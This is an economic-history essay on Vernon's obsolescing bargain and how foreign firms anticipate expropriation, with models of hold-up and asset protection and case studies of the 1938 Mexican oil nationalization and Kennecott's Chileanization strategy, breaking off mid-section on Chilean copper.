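# The obsolescing bargain and how firms move, hide or run down assets before expropriation

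## Why a firm's bargaining power falls once it has invested

The obsolescing bargain is a theory about foreign investors and the governments that host them. Raymond Vernon put it forward in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it can take its money to another country, so a government that wants a mine or a refinery has to offer good terms. Once the company has built the mine or refinery, it can't move it, and the government can ask for more. The terms the company won at the start wear away, or obsolesce.

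In the extreme case, that process ends with the government taking the property. Expropriation is a state's taking of a firm's property, with or without compensation. Nationalization is the transfer of a firm or an industry into state ownership. In creeping expropriation, new taxes, rules or contract changes gradually erode an asset's value, or the owner's control over it, without a formal taking. These were real dangers when Vernon wrote. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) cites an estimate that host governments took, without compensation, about a fifth of the value of the foreign investment that developing countries already held in 1956 or received by 1972.

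### Vernon's model in steps

Vernon had natural resources in mind when he described the obsolescing bargain. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, a review of Vernon's three main books on multinationals, places the idea in his discussion of that sector, within a larger argument that companies with global interests and states with national ones were bound to collide. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a later paper by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, covers the mechanism more fully. They write that the company starts out ahead because it can invest in several places and knows how to extract the ore or oil when the host country doesn't, so the government offers tax holidays and other inducements.

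Once the company invests, much of what it has spent is sunk cost, money it can't recover by selling or moving what it bought. A copper mine's shaft, for example, has no second-hand market. Eden and her co-authors describe such assets as hostages. Andersson (1989) points out in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries* that timing makes the company's position worse. The company bears its costs before it collects its returns, while the host has already received its benefits by the time it starts to pay, as profits flow out of the country.

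Meanwhile, local firms learn the technology, and economic development gives the country better access to foreign markets and equipment, so it could replace the foreign firm if it had to. Officials also find out how profitable the project is. If profits are far higher than anyone expected and are visibly leaving the country, the original terms start to look like a mistake.

Renegotiation follows, and it can end anywhere between a higher royalty and a complete takeover. By Andersson's test, a takeover makes economic sense only if the state can earn more by running the business than by taxing the foreign owner. Say a mine earns 100 a year in foreign hands and the treasury can collect 60 of that. If the state's own managers would earn only 50 from the same mine, the government does better to keep taxing the owner. If they have learned enough to earn 70, it does better to take over the mine. Local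 learning therefore affects the kind of demand the company faces as well as its size.

### The hold-up problem

A hold-up problem arises when one party must spend money on something that has no value outside a particular deal, and the other party can reopen the deal afterwards. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) argues that the relation between a host country and a multinational is a classic case that is hard to cure. It uses Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation. In the model's symmetric form, each side receives what it would have if the talks failed, plus half of whatever an agreement adds.

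In a hypothetical example, a mine costs 60 to build and will bring in 100, with no running costs. Before construction, both sides get nothing if talks fail, and an agreement creates a gain of 40. If they split that gain equally, the company takes 80 of the revenue, which covers its cost of 60 and leaves it 20, and the government takes the other 20.

Suppose the company has built the mine and the government reopens negotiations. The company can't recover the 60 it spent. If talks fail, it gets nothing, and if the country can't operate the mine, the government gets nothing either. The two sides therefore split the full 100 equally, and the company's 50 leaves it with a loss of 10. Sinking the money causes this loss even if nobody in the host country has learned to run the mine. Now suppose local engineers could run it and bring in 80. The government can get 80 without a deal, so an agreement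 adds only 20, and the company's half is 10. It has lost 50 of its 60. A company that expects this won't build the mine, and the country won't get even the 20 it would have received under the original deal.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal add a second mechanism, which would operate even if nobody were waiting for the company's costs to be sunk. Let P be the company's share of the resource profits and R the total profits, so the country keeps (1 − P)R. A larger P leaves the country a smaller share but encourages the company to explore and invest, which raises R. A poor country therefore gains by raising P until a further increase would lose it as much as it brings in. On their account, the best P for the country falls as it develops and needs the company less. The government knows when it signs that a share that is right at the time will look too generous ten years later.

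Mongolia, for example, passed a minerals law in 1997 that the United States Geological Survey described as the most liberal in the world at the time. The law provided for stability agreements, contracts in which a government promises not to change the terms for a set period, typically 20 to 60 years. Mongolia's first agreement with the mining company Centerra Gold exempted the company from income tax for ten years. In 2006, when commodity prices were booming, Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax, and Zambia did the same in 2008.

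A better contract doesn't solve the problem. The two sides may choose New York or London law, but no court in either place can impose a heavy penalty on a sovereign state that breaks the deal. Joint ownership, the usual remedy when two private firms face a hold-up, fails too. The government can wait until the joint company has spent the money, then threaten its right to operate unless the government gets more shares. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal judge that investment treaties between states work better than contractual promises, but the treaties haven't stopped expropriation.

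### What investors do when they see it coming

Eaton and Gersovitz built a model in which investors foresee exactly when a government would seize their assets, whereas Vernon's account can suggest that companies invest without seeing the danger.

Output in the model depends on capital K, management H and labour L. Capital covers plant, equipment and inventories, which stay in the country after a seizure, while management covers technical knowledge, organisation and access to overseas markets, which leave with the foreign investors. A government that seizes the plant gets all of its output but has to run it with only the country's own management, H₀, so its income is F(K, H₀, L). If it doesn't seize the plant, it receives Y, the amount the foreign investors pay to the country. The government therefore seizes if F(K, H₀, L) is larger than Y.

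Each extra unit of capital makes seizure more tempting, so investors stop at the level where the government is indifferent between seizing and not seizing. They stop there even though another unit would earn more than the world interest rate if it were not seized. No seizure takes place, but the country has fewer factories and lower wages than it would if its government could not seize capital.

A penalty for expropriation, such as retaliation by the investors' home government, can make the host country richer, because investors can bring in more capital before the government is tempted to seize it. A tax on foreign capital can also attract more of it, within limits, because a government that already collects good revenue has less to gain from seizure. But the result on penalties depends on investors competing with one another. A single company that can choose among many host countries need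 pay each only enough to prevent a seizure. A penalty lowers that amount, so the company gains and the host country's income falls.

In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a company can also choose, at some cost, a technology that is less useful to anyone who seizes it. Their example is a plant so inflexible that it runs badly without its original mix of managers, workers and machines. They also cite work by Stephen Magee on what firms spend to conceal their production processes. Such measures can even raise total investment, because a company will put more capital into a plant that others can't run well.

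In Eaton and Gersovitz's basic model, seizure never happens, but it did happen in the twentieth century. They therefore add an unpredictable change in the supply of local managers, which occurs after the investment and before the government decides whether to seize it. Investors then knowingly take a gamble and sometimes lose. In a footnote on the obsolescing bargain, they say that if both sides expect the terms to be renegotiated, the renegotiation works like a tax that the investor has already priced in, so signing is not irrational.

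I find it harder to accept the assumption that investors will carry out the punishment, by withdrawing their managers or refusing to come back, even when doing so no longer benefits them. Unless investors have a reputation for this, there is no equilibrium with any foreign investment.

### A maintenance decision under threat

The same logic applies to spending on an asset the company already owns. Ignoring discounting, a repair that costs 10 now and yields 4 a year for five years returns 20 if there is no risk of seizure, and any manager would approve it. But there might instead be a 30% chance each year that the government seizes the asset, without compensation, just before that year's payment.

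| Year | Chance the firm still owns the asset | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 34% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.67 |
| Total | | 7.76 |

The repair now returns about 7.8 for an outlay of 10, so the company skips it. The repair stops being worthwhile for the company once the yearly risk exceeds about 22%. This can happen without anyone being vindictive, because the company pays the full cost and expects less than half of the benefit. The repair is still worth 20 to whoever ends up owning the asset, provided a new owner can run it equally well.

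Even partial compensation can restore the incentive to make the repair. The company expects to lose 12.2 of the 20 to seizure, which leaves 7.8, or 2.2 less than the repair costs. If the government promised to pay about 18% of the lost payments, the repair would break even. But the compensation has to depend on whether the company makes the repair. A flat sum for the asset, paid whether the company has maintained it or let it rust, would still leave an expected return of 7.8 on a repair that costs 10.

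The timing of returns matters as much as their total. A different job that also costs 10 but returns all 20 in the first year has an expected value of 14, so it goes ahead. A company under threat will therefore drop slow projects and keep quick ones. In mining, the quick project is often high-grading, or taking the richest ore first, which raises output for a while but leaves poorer ore behind.

### Four options before a seizure

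Andersson argues that a company can respond to a tax after it is imposed by cutting operations to a minimum, changing the quality of what it produces, or shifting profits abroad through the prices its subsidiaries charge one another. He assumes that it can do nothing after a takeover, so it must prepare any defence during the anticipation period, the time between when it first expects seizure and the seizure itself. The bargaining and maintenance examples suggest four things the firm can do in that period.

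The company can run the asset down by cutting maintenance, exploration or new investment. This suits assets that are fixed in place and need constant spending to stay productive, such as oil fields, mines and plantations. In the mining example, running the asset down keeps the company from adding to the original 60 but doesn't recover it. It is also risky, because visible neglect gives the government a reason to step in sooner.

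Moving an asset out of the country improves the company's position if talks fail. Suppose the mining company could take its equipment away and sell it for the full 60. It would then have 60 without a deal, and an agreement would add 40. With half of that gain, the company would end up with 80, as the first contract promised. A real mine can't be moved and resold so completely, but a company can move cash, stocks of metal, ships and skilled staff, and it can transfer the legal ownership of a patent abroad. Eden and colleagues cite a study of Canada's National Energy Program in which foreign oil companies could not move the oil fields but defeated the policy by shifting drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling new investments and enlisting the American government.

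Firms can hide information such as production methods, geological data and profits, and a government can't claim what it doesn't know about. If the mining company could conceal 30 of its 100 in revenue from a government unable to run the mine, the two would split the visible 70 equally and the company would end up with 65, just enough to cover its costs. Secrecy has drawbacks, however, because staff have to know a process to use it, and any local engineer the company trains might run the plant later.

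The last option is to make seizure costly, which suits assets that can't be moved or hidden. A company can build a subsidiary that depends on the parent for parts, technology or customers. Andersson observes that many multinationals gave up control of extraction and processing in the 1970s and concentrated on distribution and transport. Eden and colleagues list forming alliances with local firms and spreading factories over several countries, and Theodore Moran's study of Chilean copper describes a company that recruited allies before it was nationalized. In the mining example, suppose the government can't run the mine alone and would also lose 40 in loans and trade if it seized the mine. The company's share then rises from 50 to 70, and the mine is worth building again.

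Companies can combine these measures, but the measures sometimes conflict. For example, a firm that moves its best engineers abroad makes a takeover less useful to the state, but it also gives up some of the output it was trying to protect.

### Objections to the model

Governments largely stopped seizing foreign companies soon after Vernon published, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with his argument. In Andersson's figures, which cover 1960 to 1985, nationalizations peaked in 1975, then fell to an average of 16 a year in 1977–1979 and 2.5 a year in the first half of the 1980s, the lowest level in the record. Developing countries were still gaining skills and market access over those years, so by Vernon's reasoning seizures should have become more common, as people widely expected.

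One defence of the obsolescing bargain is that governments replaced open expropriation with subtler methods, known as creeping expropriation. Andersson tested this against data on American-owned affiliates in developing countries. Between 1977 and 1982, the share that reported performance requirements, such as minimum exports or local hiring, fell from 11% to 9%, while the share receiving investment incentives rose from 11.9% to 15%. Governments seem to have been trying to attract firms. The tax figures are less clear. Among manufacturers in his import-substituting group, which sold mainly to local markets, foreign income taxes rose from about 51% to 65% of income, but profits had fallen, and he calculates that governments' real revenue from these taxes grew only a little. He concludes that substitution doesn't explain the decline in open expropriation, though the rising tax ratio makes that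 explanation slightly more plausible than he allows.

Other explanations he considers include a shortage of attractive targets, lower commodity prices and better corporate defences. He doubts that any of them is enough alone, and notes that investment in developing countries didn't fall until after the peak in seizures. He favours an explanation based on indirect costs. A government that seizes one company may frighten off other investors and lenders, and foreign exchange had become more valuable in the unstable world economy of the late 1970s. This is compatible with Eaton and Gersovitz's view that a threat can shape investment even if no seizure takes place. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a decade with few seizures could mean either that the threat has gone or that everyone has adapted to it. Vernon thought the calm of the 1990s was temporary. Eden reports that Vernon's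 last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), warned of a repeat in Asia, where foreigners were investing in large public utility projects.

Another objection is that the pattern depends on the industry. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power did explain the outcomes, but he found that manufacturing lacks the built-in obsolescence of mining and oil. A manufacturer that keeps introducing new products and methods gives the host country a continuing reason to want it there. Eden and colleagues cite a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico in which Bennett and Sharpe found that power shifted in the opposite direction from the one Vernon described. The government was strongest when the companies were first seeking access to its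 market, and the carmakers gained power afterwards as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers.

Kobrin's finding narrows and improves Vernon's claim. A firm's bargaining position depends on whether its technology changes faster than the host country can learn it, so a car company is better placed than a copper mine. But Kobrin measured bargaining success by the percentage of the subsidiary that the parent owned, which misses cases where a government leaves ownership alone and still takes most of the profit.

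Eden, Lenway and Schuler go further and drop both the emphasis on entry and the assumption that a firm's bargaining power declines after it invests. Few governments now screen foreign investors at the border, they argue, and many compete to attract them. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over the policies that affect an industry. Their goals differ but may overlap, and the outcome depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints. Voters, unions and international commitments limit what a government can concede. A company can gain legitimacy through local partnerships, which gives it some protection. Vernon's model becomes a special case. The new model fits more of the evidence, but because it allows power to shift either way, it gives less guidance about what will happen to a particular firm. For a company with most of its capital in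 one immovable site, the older, cruder model is still more useful.

Governments may be less free to reopen deals than Vernon supposed. Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells have argued that governments should get the terms right at the start rather than sign a weak contract and count on improving it later. Stability agreements and investment treaties strengthen the case for this, since they can make a tax exemption so expensive to undo that it outlasts several governments. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal think the treaties can leave developing countries worse off as a group, because a few poor countries sign to attract investors, the rest follow so as not to lose out, and all of them give up the power to renegotiate. Eaton and Gersovitz found that a country benefits when its government binds itself, but they assumed that investors compete for the host. When hosts compete for the investor, the company can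 get the benefit of a binding promise instead.

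## Mexican oil, 1917–1938

On 18 March 1938, President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalized Mexico's foreign-owned oil companies. Noel Maurer, in *The Empire Struck Back*, calls this the first large expropriation of foreign-owned natural resources outside the Communist world. By then, Mexican output had fallen far below its 1921 peak, and foreign companies had turned to Venezuela. Most of the evidence suggests that output fell because wells filled with salt water, rather than because companies ran down their assets. The main British company was still developing a new field in the 1930s.

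### Article 27 and the end of the boom

From 1884, Mexico freely granted mineral concessions to foreigners and let its citizens sell them oil land. Article 27 of the 1917 constitution reversed this by making everything under the soil national property. Rubio notes in *The Role of Mexico in the First World Oil Shortage* that in principle the article didn't apply to rights companies already held. According to Thayer Watkins of San José State University, Mexico's Supreme Court repeatedly ruled that oil rights on land bought before 1 May 1917 were private property. Successive governments nevertheless raised taxes, issued new regulations and set aside land for the state to explore. American companies called for intervention and sanctions, and the United States, Britain and France protested through the 1920s.

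The companies complained of creeping expropriation, but they kept buying. Standard Oil of New Jersey (Jersey Standard) acquired its first Mexican producer late in 1917, a few months after Article 27 took effect. In *Oil and Revolution in Mexico*, Brown (1993) found no sign that the new law worried the executive in charge. Jersey Standard bought the subsidiary for about $2.5 million and had $32.6 million in it by 1922. In 1919 Royal Dutch-Shell paid a reported £10 million for control of El Águila, the British-owned Mexican Eagle Oil Company.

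Mexico produced 203 million barrels in 1921, about a quarter of the world's oil. In the series Brown reproduces, output then fell to 184 million barrels in 1922, 152 million in 1923 and 141 million in 1924. Maurer finds that it declined continuously until 1933. Mexico's share of world production had fallen to 3.6% by 1931, and its output took more than fifty years to return to the 1921 level.

### Salt water or fear of seizure

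In the richest fields, near Tuxpan on the Gulf coast, the oil lay on top of salt water and came up under its own pressure. Many companies held small leases over the same reservoir, so a company that extracted its oil slowly lost some to its neighbours. Salt water reached El Águila's wells at Alazán in 1918. Late in 1920, El Águila, the Texas Company and Jersey Standard's subsidiary discussed slowing the flow in three fields. Brown reports that they agreed on nothing and that managers decided to drill more wells instead.

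A company may pump fast because it expects seizure or because its neighbours can drain the same oil, so the speed of extraction doesn't show which threat mattered. The order in which El Águila used its land is better evidence. It drained its small leases first, where rivals could reach the same oil, and told investors in 1921 that it was saving a large zone where it was the sole owner. This order makes sense if the threat came from neighbours. If the threat had come from the government, saving its best land would have meant leaving that oil for the state to take.

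The drilling figures are also evidence against fear of expropriation as the main cause of the decline. If the companies had let the industry decline because they expected to lose it, they should have cut exploration before output fell. Instead, Maurer's data show that they drilled more each year from 1922 to 1926 but found oil less often. The table also includes his index of El Águila's assets, adjusted for inflation.

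| Year | Exploratory wells drilled | Share that found oil | El Águila's assets (1921 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 317 | 64% | 100 |
| 1922 | 265 | 60% | 172 |
| 1923 | 467 | 55% | 183 |
| 1924 | 699 | 42% | 166 |
| 1925 | 801 | 37% | 145 |
| 1926 | 808 | 39% | 128 |
| 1927 | 570 | 36% | 109 |
| 1928 | 237 | 41% | 96 |
| 1929 | 114 | 28% | 92 |
| 1930 | 133 | 53% | 98 |
| 1931 | 87 | 66% | 106 |
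| 1932 | 50 | 62% | 119 |
| 1933 | 222 | 26% | 141 |
| 1934 | 157 | 22% | 168 |
| 1935 | 144 | 26% | 188 |
| 1936 | 84 | 35% | 172 |

Newer successful wells also produced less. Those drilled in 1921 started at about 18,000 barrels a day on average, and those drilled in 1930 at less than 900.

Haber, Maurer and Razo (2003) argue in *When the Law Does Not Matter* that the change in formal property rights had little effect on the industry between 1911 and 1929. The companies could coordinate their responses to new taxes or laws and ask their home governments to enforce the rights they had in practice. On this account, they kept exploring after output began to fall and gave up when they could no longer find oil at a reasonable cost. Taxes don't seem to have driven them out either. Oil taxes rose from 15% of the value of crude production in 1925 to more than 30% by 1931, but most of this came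 from import duties and domestic sales of refined products, mainly gasoline. Maurer estimates that the tax burden on crude producers fell continuously after 1922.

Jonathan Brown's 1985 article on the move to Venezuela gives politics a secondary role, while Haber and his co-authors give it almost none. In the passage that Rubio quotes, Brown wrote that Mexican oil had lost its competitiveness, "a loss reinforced but not caused by revolutionary nationalism". After 1922 Venezuela had enormously productive wells around Lake Maracaibo, and tankers could carry the oil out cheaply. It also had a dictator who kept labour quiet and a petroleum law that suited the companies.

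Rubio objects that both sides focus too narrowly on Mexico. The working paper behind her article, *The Role of Mexico in the First Oil Shortage*, tracks American exports of drilling equipment, which rose sixfold in real terms between 1922 and 1930. Mexico took 33% of them in 1922, 9% in 1925 and under 4% in 1930. The value sent to Mexico fell by only about a quarter, so the companies were expanding almost entirely elsewhere rather than abandoning the country. Mexico still received more equipment than Venezuela in 1924, but Venezuela overtook it in 1925.

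Rubio also doubts that Mexico was short of oil. In 1920, a United States Geological Survey official estimated its reserves at 4.5 billion barrels, against 105 million in Venezuela. Even after subtracting everything Mexico produced afterwards, it was still slightly ahead of Venezuela in 1935. In 1927, Mexican crude delivered to refineries on the American Atlantic coast cost $1.69 a barrel, compared with $1.49 for Venezuelan crude and $2.05 for Colombian. Yet by the end of the decade, Colombia was getting more American drilling equipment than Mexico. Rubio gives more weight to the American market, where oil from new fields in California and Oklahoma replaced imports. The United States bought 125 million barrels of Mexican crude in 1921 and only 26 million in 1927.

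These figures weaken the claim that Mexico simply ran out of oil, but they are little evidence that fear caused the decline. The reserve estimate dates from the peak of the boom, and delivered prices measure the cost of oil that companies had already found, when their problem was finding more. Companies would move drilling equipment to another country in response to either political risk or poor prospects, so the export figures can't distinguish between the two. Salt water and competitive drilling explain why the old fields failed, but nationalism may partly explain why the companies preferred to look for new oil in Venezuela.

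### Investment at Poza Rica

El Águila's behaviour in the 1930s is hard to reconcile with the idea that oil companies were generally running down their assets. In 1930 it found oil at Poza Rica, inland from Tuxpan, in the zone it had been holding in reserve, and production began in 1932. El Águila developed the field even though it cost more to work than the company's earlier ones, needed new pipelines, and was 41% under federal land. The company's return on assets, which had fallen to zero by 1928, had recovered to 7% by 1934.

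Maurer writes that every company in his sample was disinvesting by 1931, but his table shows El Águila's assets rising by 77% between 1931 and 1935. Falling prices early in the decade could explain some of the increase, because they raise the real value of old equipment without new spending, but they can't explain all of it. American exports of oil machinery to Mexico also rose briefly in 1932–34 as the field came into use.

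The index then fell by 22% between 1935 and 1937, which may reflect ordinary depreciation after the construction work ended or caution during the growing labour conflict. Yet in May 1937 El Águila agreed to pay a 35% royalty to develop the federal part of Poza Rica, and the agreement took effect in November, four months before the seizure. The company would have had little use for the deal if it had been sure of losing the field. If it only feared seizure, it might have found the royalty worth paying, since on Eaton and Gersovitz's reasoning the revenue would make seizure less tempting to the government.

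The American companies had nothing comparable to develop. Mexican Petroleum, which Jersey Standard acquired in 1932 when it bought the parent company, lost money in most years of the decade. Penn-Mex, another American producer, closed operations in three places, also in 1932, and blamed the falling output of its wells.

### The labour conflict and the decree

Strikes had troubled the industry since 1915, and in 1935 Mexican Petroleum closed facilities rather than compromise with its workers. On 3 November 1936 a national oil workers' union presented a single contract to all the companies. The union wanted a pay increase of $8.3 million, 18 paid holidays, longer vacations, health insurance, and control over hiring for all but 110 positions in the industry. The companies complained that they had ten days to approve a 165-page document, and they refused to give up control over staffing.

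Cárdenas appointed a commission, which reported in August 1937 that the companies could afford an increase of $7.3 million. The companies calculated that the same terms would cost $10.7 million. Their accounts showed profits of $3.7 million for 1936, or about $7 million before depreciation, so on those figures even the commission's $7.3 million would have taken all of their cash flow. The government believed they had earned $15.4 million, more than twice the commission's figure.

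In early 1938 the companies offered $6.5 million if they could keep complete control over staffing. The offer was within $800,000 of the government's figure, but the union expected it to lead to large layoffs and turned it down. The labour board made the award and gave the union more say over personnel, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision at the start of March. On 15 March the companies said they couldn't comply. The board suspended all labour contracts, workers began seizing loading terminals and shutting pipelines, and Cárdenas announced the nationalization on 18 March.

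Maurer concludes that the seizure came out of a labour dispute that got out of control. Watkins sees a concerted effort by Cárdenas and union leaders to take over foreign property, and points to the government's earlier seizures of the railways, cotton farms and sisal industry. The two accounts imply different amounts of warning for the companies. Maurer is more persuasive about Cárdenas's intentions, since the president ordered an end to a wildcat strike at Poza Rica in 1937 and, after another strike against El Águila, accused the workers of turning the country against the labour movement. But the earlier seizures would have alarmed any foreign owner, whatever Cárdenas intended. Jersey Standard had also lost its properties in Spain in 1927 and in Bolivia in March 1937. The companies therefore had at least a year to consider the general risk of expropriation, and about two weeks after the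 court's ruling when the danger in Mexico was immediate.

### What the companies moved before the seizure

In those two weeks, Mexican Petroleum closed 23 wells, shut its plant at Mata Redonda and moved oil from storage in the fields to the port of Tampico. It also wrote to every employee that it could not comply with the labour board's order. Maurer, who takes these details from Brown's work on the dispute, presumes that the company wanted to export the oil quickly. Of these steps, moving the oil comes closest to asset flight, although Maurer only infers its purpose. Closing a well leaves the oil in the ground for the next owner, so it was more useful for pressuring the government than for saving property.

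Evidence for anything else is thin. Maurer reports no withdrawals of bank deposits in those weeks and no removal of rolling stock, company records or staff. He mentions tankers only after the seizure, when a state court in Alabama refused to stop the Mexican consul from taking possession of some of them. If their former owners had sent those ships to an American port for safety, it didn't work. His only report of missing equipment is from 1940, when the general manager of Pemex, the new state oil company, accused its workers of "removing" company property.

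The best-documented withdrawal was in 1932. South Penn Oil, which owned 55% of Penn-Mex, reduced the par value of the shares from $25 to $1 and allowed the directors to pay dividends out of any available funds, earned or not. The directors paid a special dividend of $5.18 a share, and four days later South Penn sold its remaining stake to the American oil company Sinclair for $1 a share plus $18.75 in later payments. South Penn got its cash out six years before the nationalization. But Penn-Mex's wells were already failing, and Sinclair probably would not have paid so much if an early seizure had seemed certain.

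The government also accused the companies of hiding profits through transfer pricing, by selling oil too cheaply to their own affiliates abroad. Maurer doubts that Jersey Standard did this, because it would have been moving income from Mexico, which had no corporate income tax, to the United States, which charged up to 19%. But avoiding tax wasn't the only possible motive, since low reported profits also helped a company argue that it couldn't afford higher wages. Maurer's argument about American tax also doesn't cover El Águila, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the government's estimate of profits and the companies' books. The government put El Águila's 1936 profit at $11.9 million, while the company reported $3.9 million.

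The American companies may have moved so little because they had little worth moving. Maurer argues that their Mexican fields were declining and expensive, while their properties in Venezuela and elsewhere were worth far more. Giving in to a union in Mexico might have encouraged demands in those countries. The companies also expected Washington to protect them. They relied on making seizure costly to Mexico, but most of that cost came after the seizure.

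### The boycott and the silver sanctions

The companies began trying to stop Mexico from selling its oil only after the decree. Britain imposed an official boycott, but it had bought very little Mexican oil. An American federal court dismissed a case over $1.7 million worth of oil that El Águila claimed, ruling that a foreign state was immune from such suits. Belgian and Dutch courts took the same view. In France, El Águila won at first, then lost on appeal and had to compensate distributors who had waited ten months for their oil. American middlemen arranged barter deals with Germany and Italy, and Pemex turned to the growing domestic market.

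The boycott began after the seizure, so lower exports from then on don't show that the companies had damaged or neglected the fields beforehand.

Pressure from the American government worked better. Secretary of State Cordell Hull persuaded the Treasury to suspend its purchases of Mexican silver, which had provided 24% of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, about twice as much as oil taxes. According to Maurer, the companies had planned this with Hull because President Roosevelt's policy of non-intervention in Latin America made him reluctant to act for them.

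### The settlements

Sinclair settled first, in 1940, for $8 million and the right to buy 20 million barrels at 25 cents below the market price, a discount worth another $5 million. The other American companies held out until Mexico and the United States appointed two engineers to value the companies' property. In April 1942 the engineers awarded them $24 million, of which Jersey Standard received $18.4 million. Mexico eventually paid almost $6 million more than the agreed amount. El Águila settled for $81.5 million after the war, when Mexico wanted American credit to expand its oil industry and Washington made a settlement with the British a condition of the credit. With later additions, Mexico paid El Águila $132.8 million between 1948 and 1962.

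Maurer compares these sums with the companies' market value, after adjusting the payments for inflation and discounting them to 1938 at 3.2% a year. Jersey Standard had paid the equivalent of $19.2 million for Mexican Petroleum and received $19.4 million. El Águila's shares were worth $12.2 million in 1936, and it received $43.6 million. Historians had usually described the British settlement as a Mexican victory. Lorenzo Meyer, for example, wrote that Mexico had paid only a third of the property's total value, since it refused to pay in full for oil still in the ground. Maurer's figures are good evidence against the idea that the companies went uncompensated, but they depend on the share price being a fair measure of what El Águila lost.

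That is doubtful. El Águila was selling in 1936 for about three times its reported yearly profit of $3.9 million, even though it had a promising new field. Investors seem to have expected those earnings to end soon, and seizure was one way that could happen. A market price that includes the danger of expropriation understates what the company would be worth without that danger. At ten times earnings, El Águila would have been worth $39 million, which is close to what Mexico paid.

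Maurer's discount rate is also low for promises from a government that had just seized the property. Discounted at 8%, El Águila's payments come to roughly $20 million in 1938 money, still well above the market value but only half of the higher valuation. For Jersey Standard, the comparison uses a 1932 price, set during the Depression while Congress was debating a tariff on imported oil. Maurer argues that the assets didn't gain value afterwards, because the subsidiary kept losing money and paid no dividends.

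Mexico gained less from the takeover than either side might have expected. In the first eight years, the government's real income from oil, apart from taxes on gasoline and other refined products, exceeded its earlier level only in 1941. In 1940 the government had to give Pemex a 60-million-peso subsidy. Oil workers' real earnings were about the same in 1944 as in 1937. By Andersson's test, the state would have done better for some years to keep taxing the foreign owners. The industry began to bring the government more money only after American loans allowed Pemex to expand production at Poza Rica.

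## Chilean copper, 1964–1973

In July 1971, Chile nationalized its large copper mines, most of which had belonged to two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott had expected a seizure for years. It sold 51% of its mine to the state in 1967, expanded the mine without bringing new money into Chile, and arranged its finances so that lenders in America, Europe and Asia would suffer if Chile broke the deal. Anaconda invested far more and sold a majority only at the end of 1969, on credit. Both companies lost their mines, but Kennecott's precautions helped it collect a debt that Chile had stopped paying. There is little evidence that either company ran its mines down once it expected the seizure.

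Much of what outsiders know about the contrast comes from Theodore Moran, who interviewed senior managers at both companies between 1969 and 1972. His article *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973) treats Kennecott's plan as a way to spread the risk of nationalization and raise its cost. *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), an unsigned account, gives the details and appears to follow Moran closely. Moran's later book, *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975), places the dispute in a wider reaction against *dependencia*, the sense that outsiders' decisions determine a country's fate.

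### Two companies with different stakes

Kennecott owned El Teniente, the largest underground copper mine in the world, but invested only $53 million there between 1945 and 1965, about enough to keep the mine going. El Teniente produced 30% of the company's copper but only 13% of its earnings, and Kennecott had large, cheap reserves in the United States. Anaconda, whose American mines were poorer, invested $347 million in Chile over the same twenty years. By the mid-1960s it relied on Chile for 51% of its copper and 67% of its earnings.

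Kennecott had better mines at home, which could explain its low spending in Chile, but fear of nationalization did delay an expansion of El Teniente. In the late 1950s the mine was struggling to maintain its output, and engineers proposed expanding into neighbouring ore, which would raise production from 189,000 to 280,000 tons a year. The studies were encouraging, but Kennecott hesitated to commit money to a country where it was unpopular and where local people were quickly learning to run mines. Robert Haldeman, who headed its Chilean operations, had thought since the mid-1950s that nationalization was inevitable.

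Holding back investment also made a seizure more likely. A 1955 law offered lower taxes to companies that raised production, but Kennecott had already told the Chilean Congress that it planned no substantial new investment even with such incentives. Moran writes that this increased resentment and strengthened the determination to take over the mine once Chileans could run it. Anaconda's executives complained that Kennecott had soured relations for both companies.

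### How Kennecott shared out the risk

Eduardo Frei won the presidency in 1964 on a promise of "Chileanization", in which the state would buy majority stakes in the mines. Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering 51% of El Teniente. The idea had also surprised Kennecott's president, Frank Milliken. In *Presenting a Plan for Chileanization to Frank Milliken, President of Kennecott* (2010), an extract from an interview, Bob Haldeman recalls Milliken telling him that the board would fire anyone who proposed it. Haldeman gave the interview in 1993, roughly thirty years after the conversation, according to *Introduction to the Bob Haldeman Interview* (Campino, 2011).

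The sale went through in April 1967. The state copper corporation, Codelco, paid $80 million for its 51%, while Kennecott kept 49% and a contract to manage the mine for at least ten years. Kennecott also obtained a tax cut from over 80% to 44% and a revaluation of the mine's assets from about $70 million to $286 million. The main trade union federation said the state should have paid $40 million at most. As majority owner, the state would bear half of any damage that a dispute did to the mine's sales or credit, but it also had only Kennecott's 49% left to seize.

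Kennecott then lent the $80 million back to the joint company. It could have taken this money home instead, so the claim that it risked nothing new in Chile is only partly right. But it had exchanged half of an immovable mine for a debt guaranteed by the Chilean government and governed by New York law. If Chile didn't pay, Kennecott could sue in an American court and ask it to freeze Chilean property in the United States.

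The United States Agency for International Development (AID) insured this loan against expropriation. A seizure could leave AID facing a claim larger than the whole mine's book value before the revaluation, which would give the agency a strong reason to press Chile to pay instead. Another American agency, the Export-Import Bank, lent the joint company $110 million, to be repaid over ten to fifteen years while Kennecott ran the mine. If Chile ended the management contract, the bank would want its money back and could refuse Chile further credit.

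Kennecott expected the two agencies to join it in lobbying Congress to apply the Hickenlooper amendment, a law on cutting off aid to countries that took American property. Kennecott's managers scorned companies that expected Washington to apply the law automatically.

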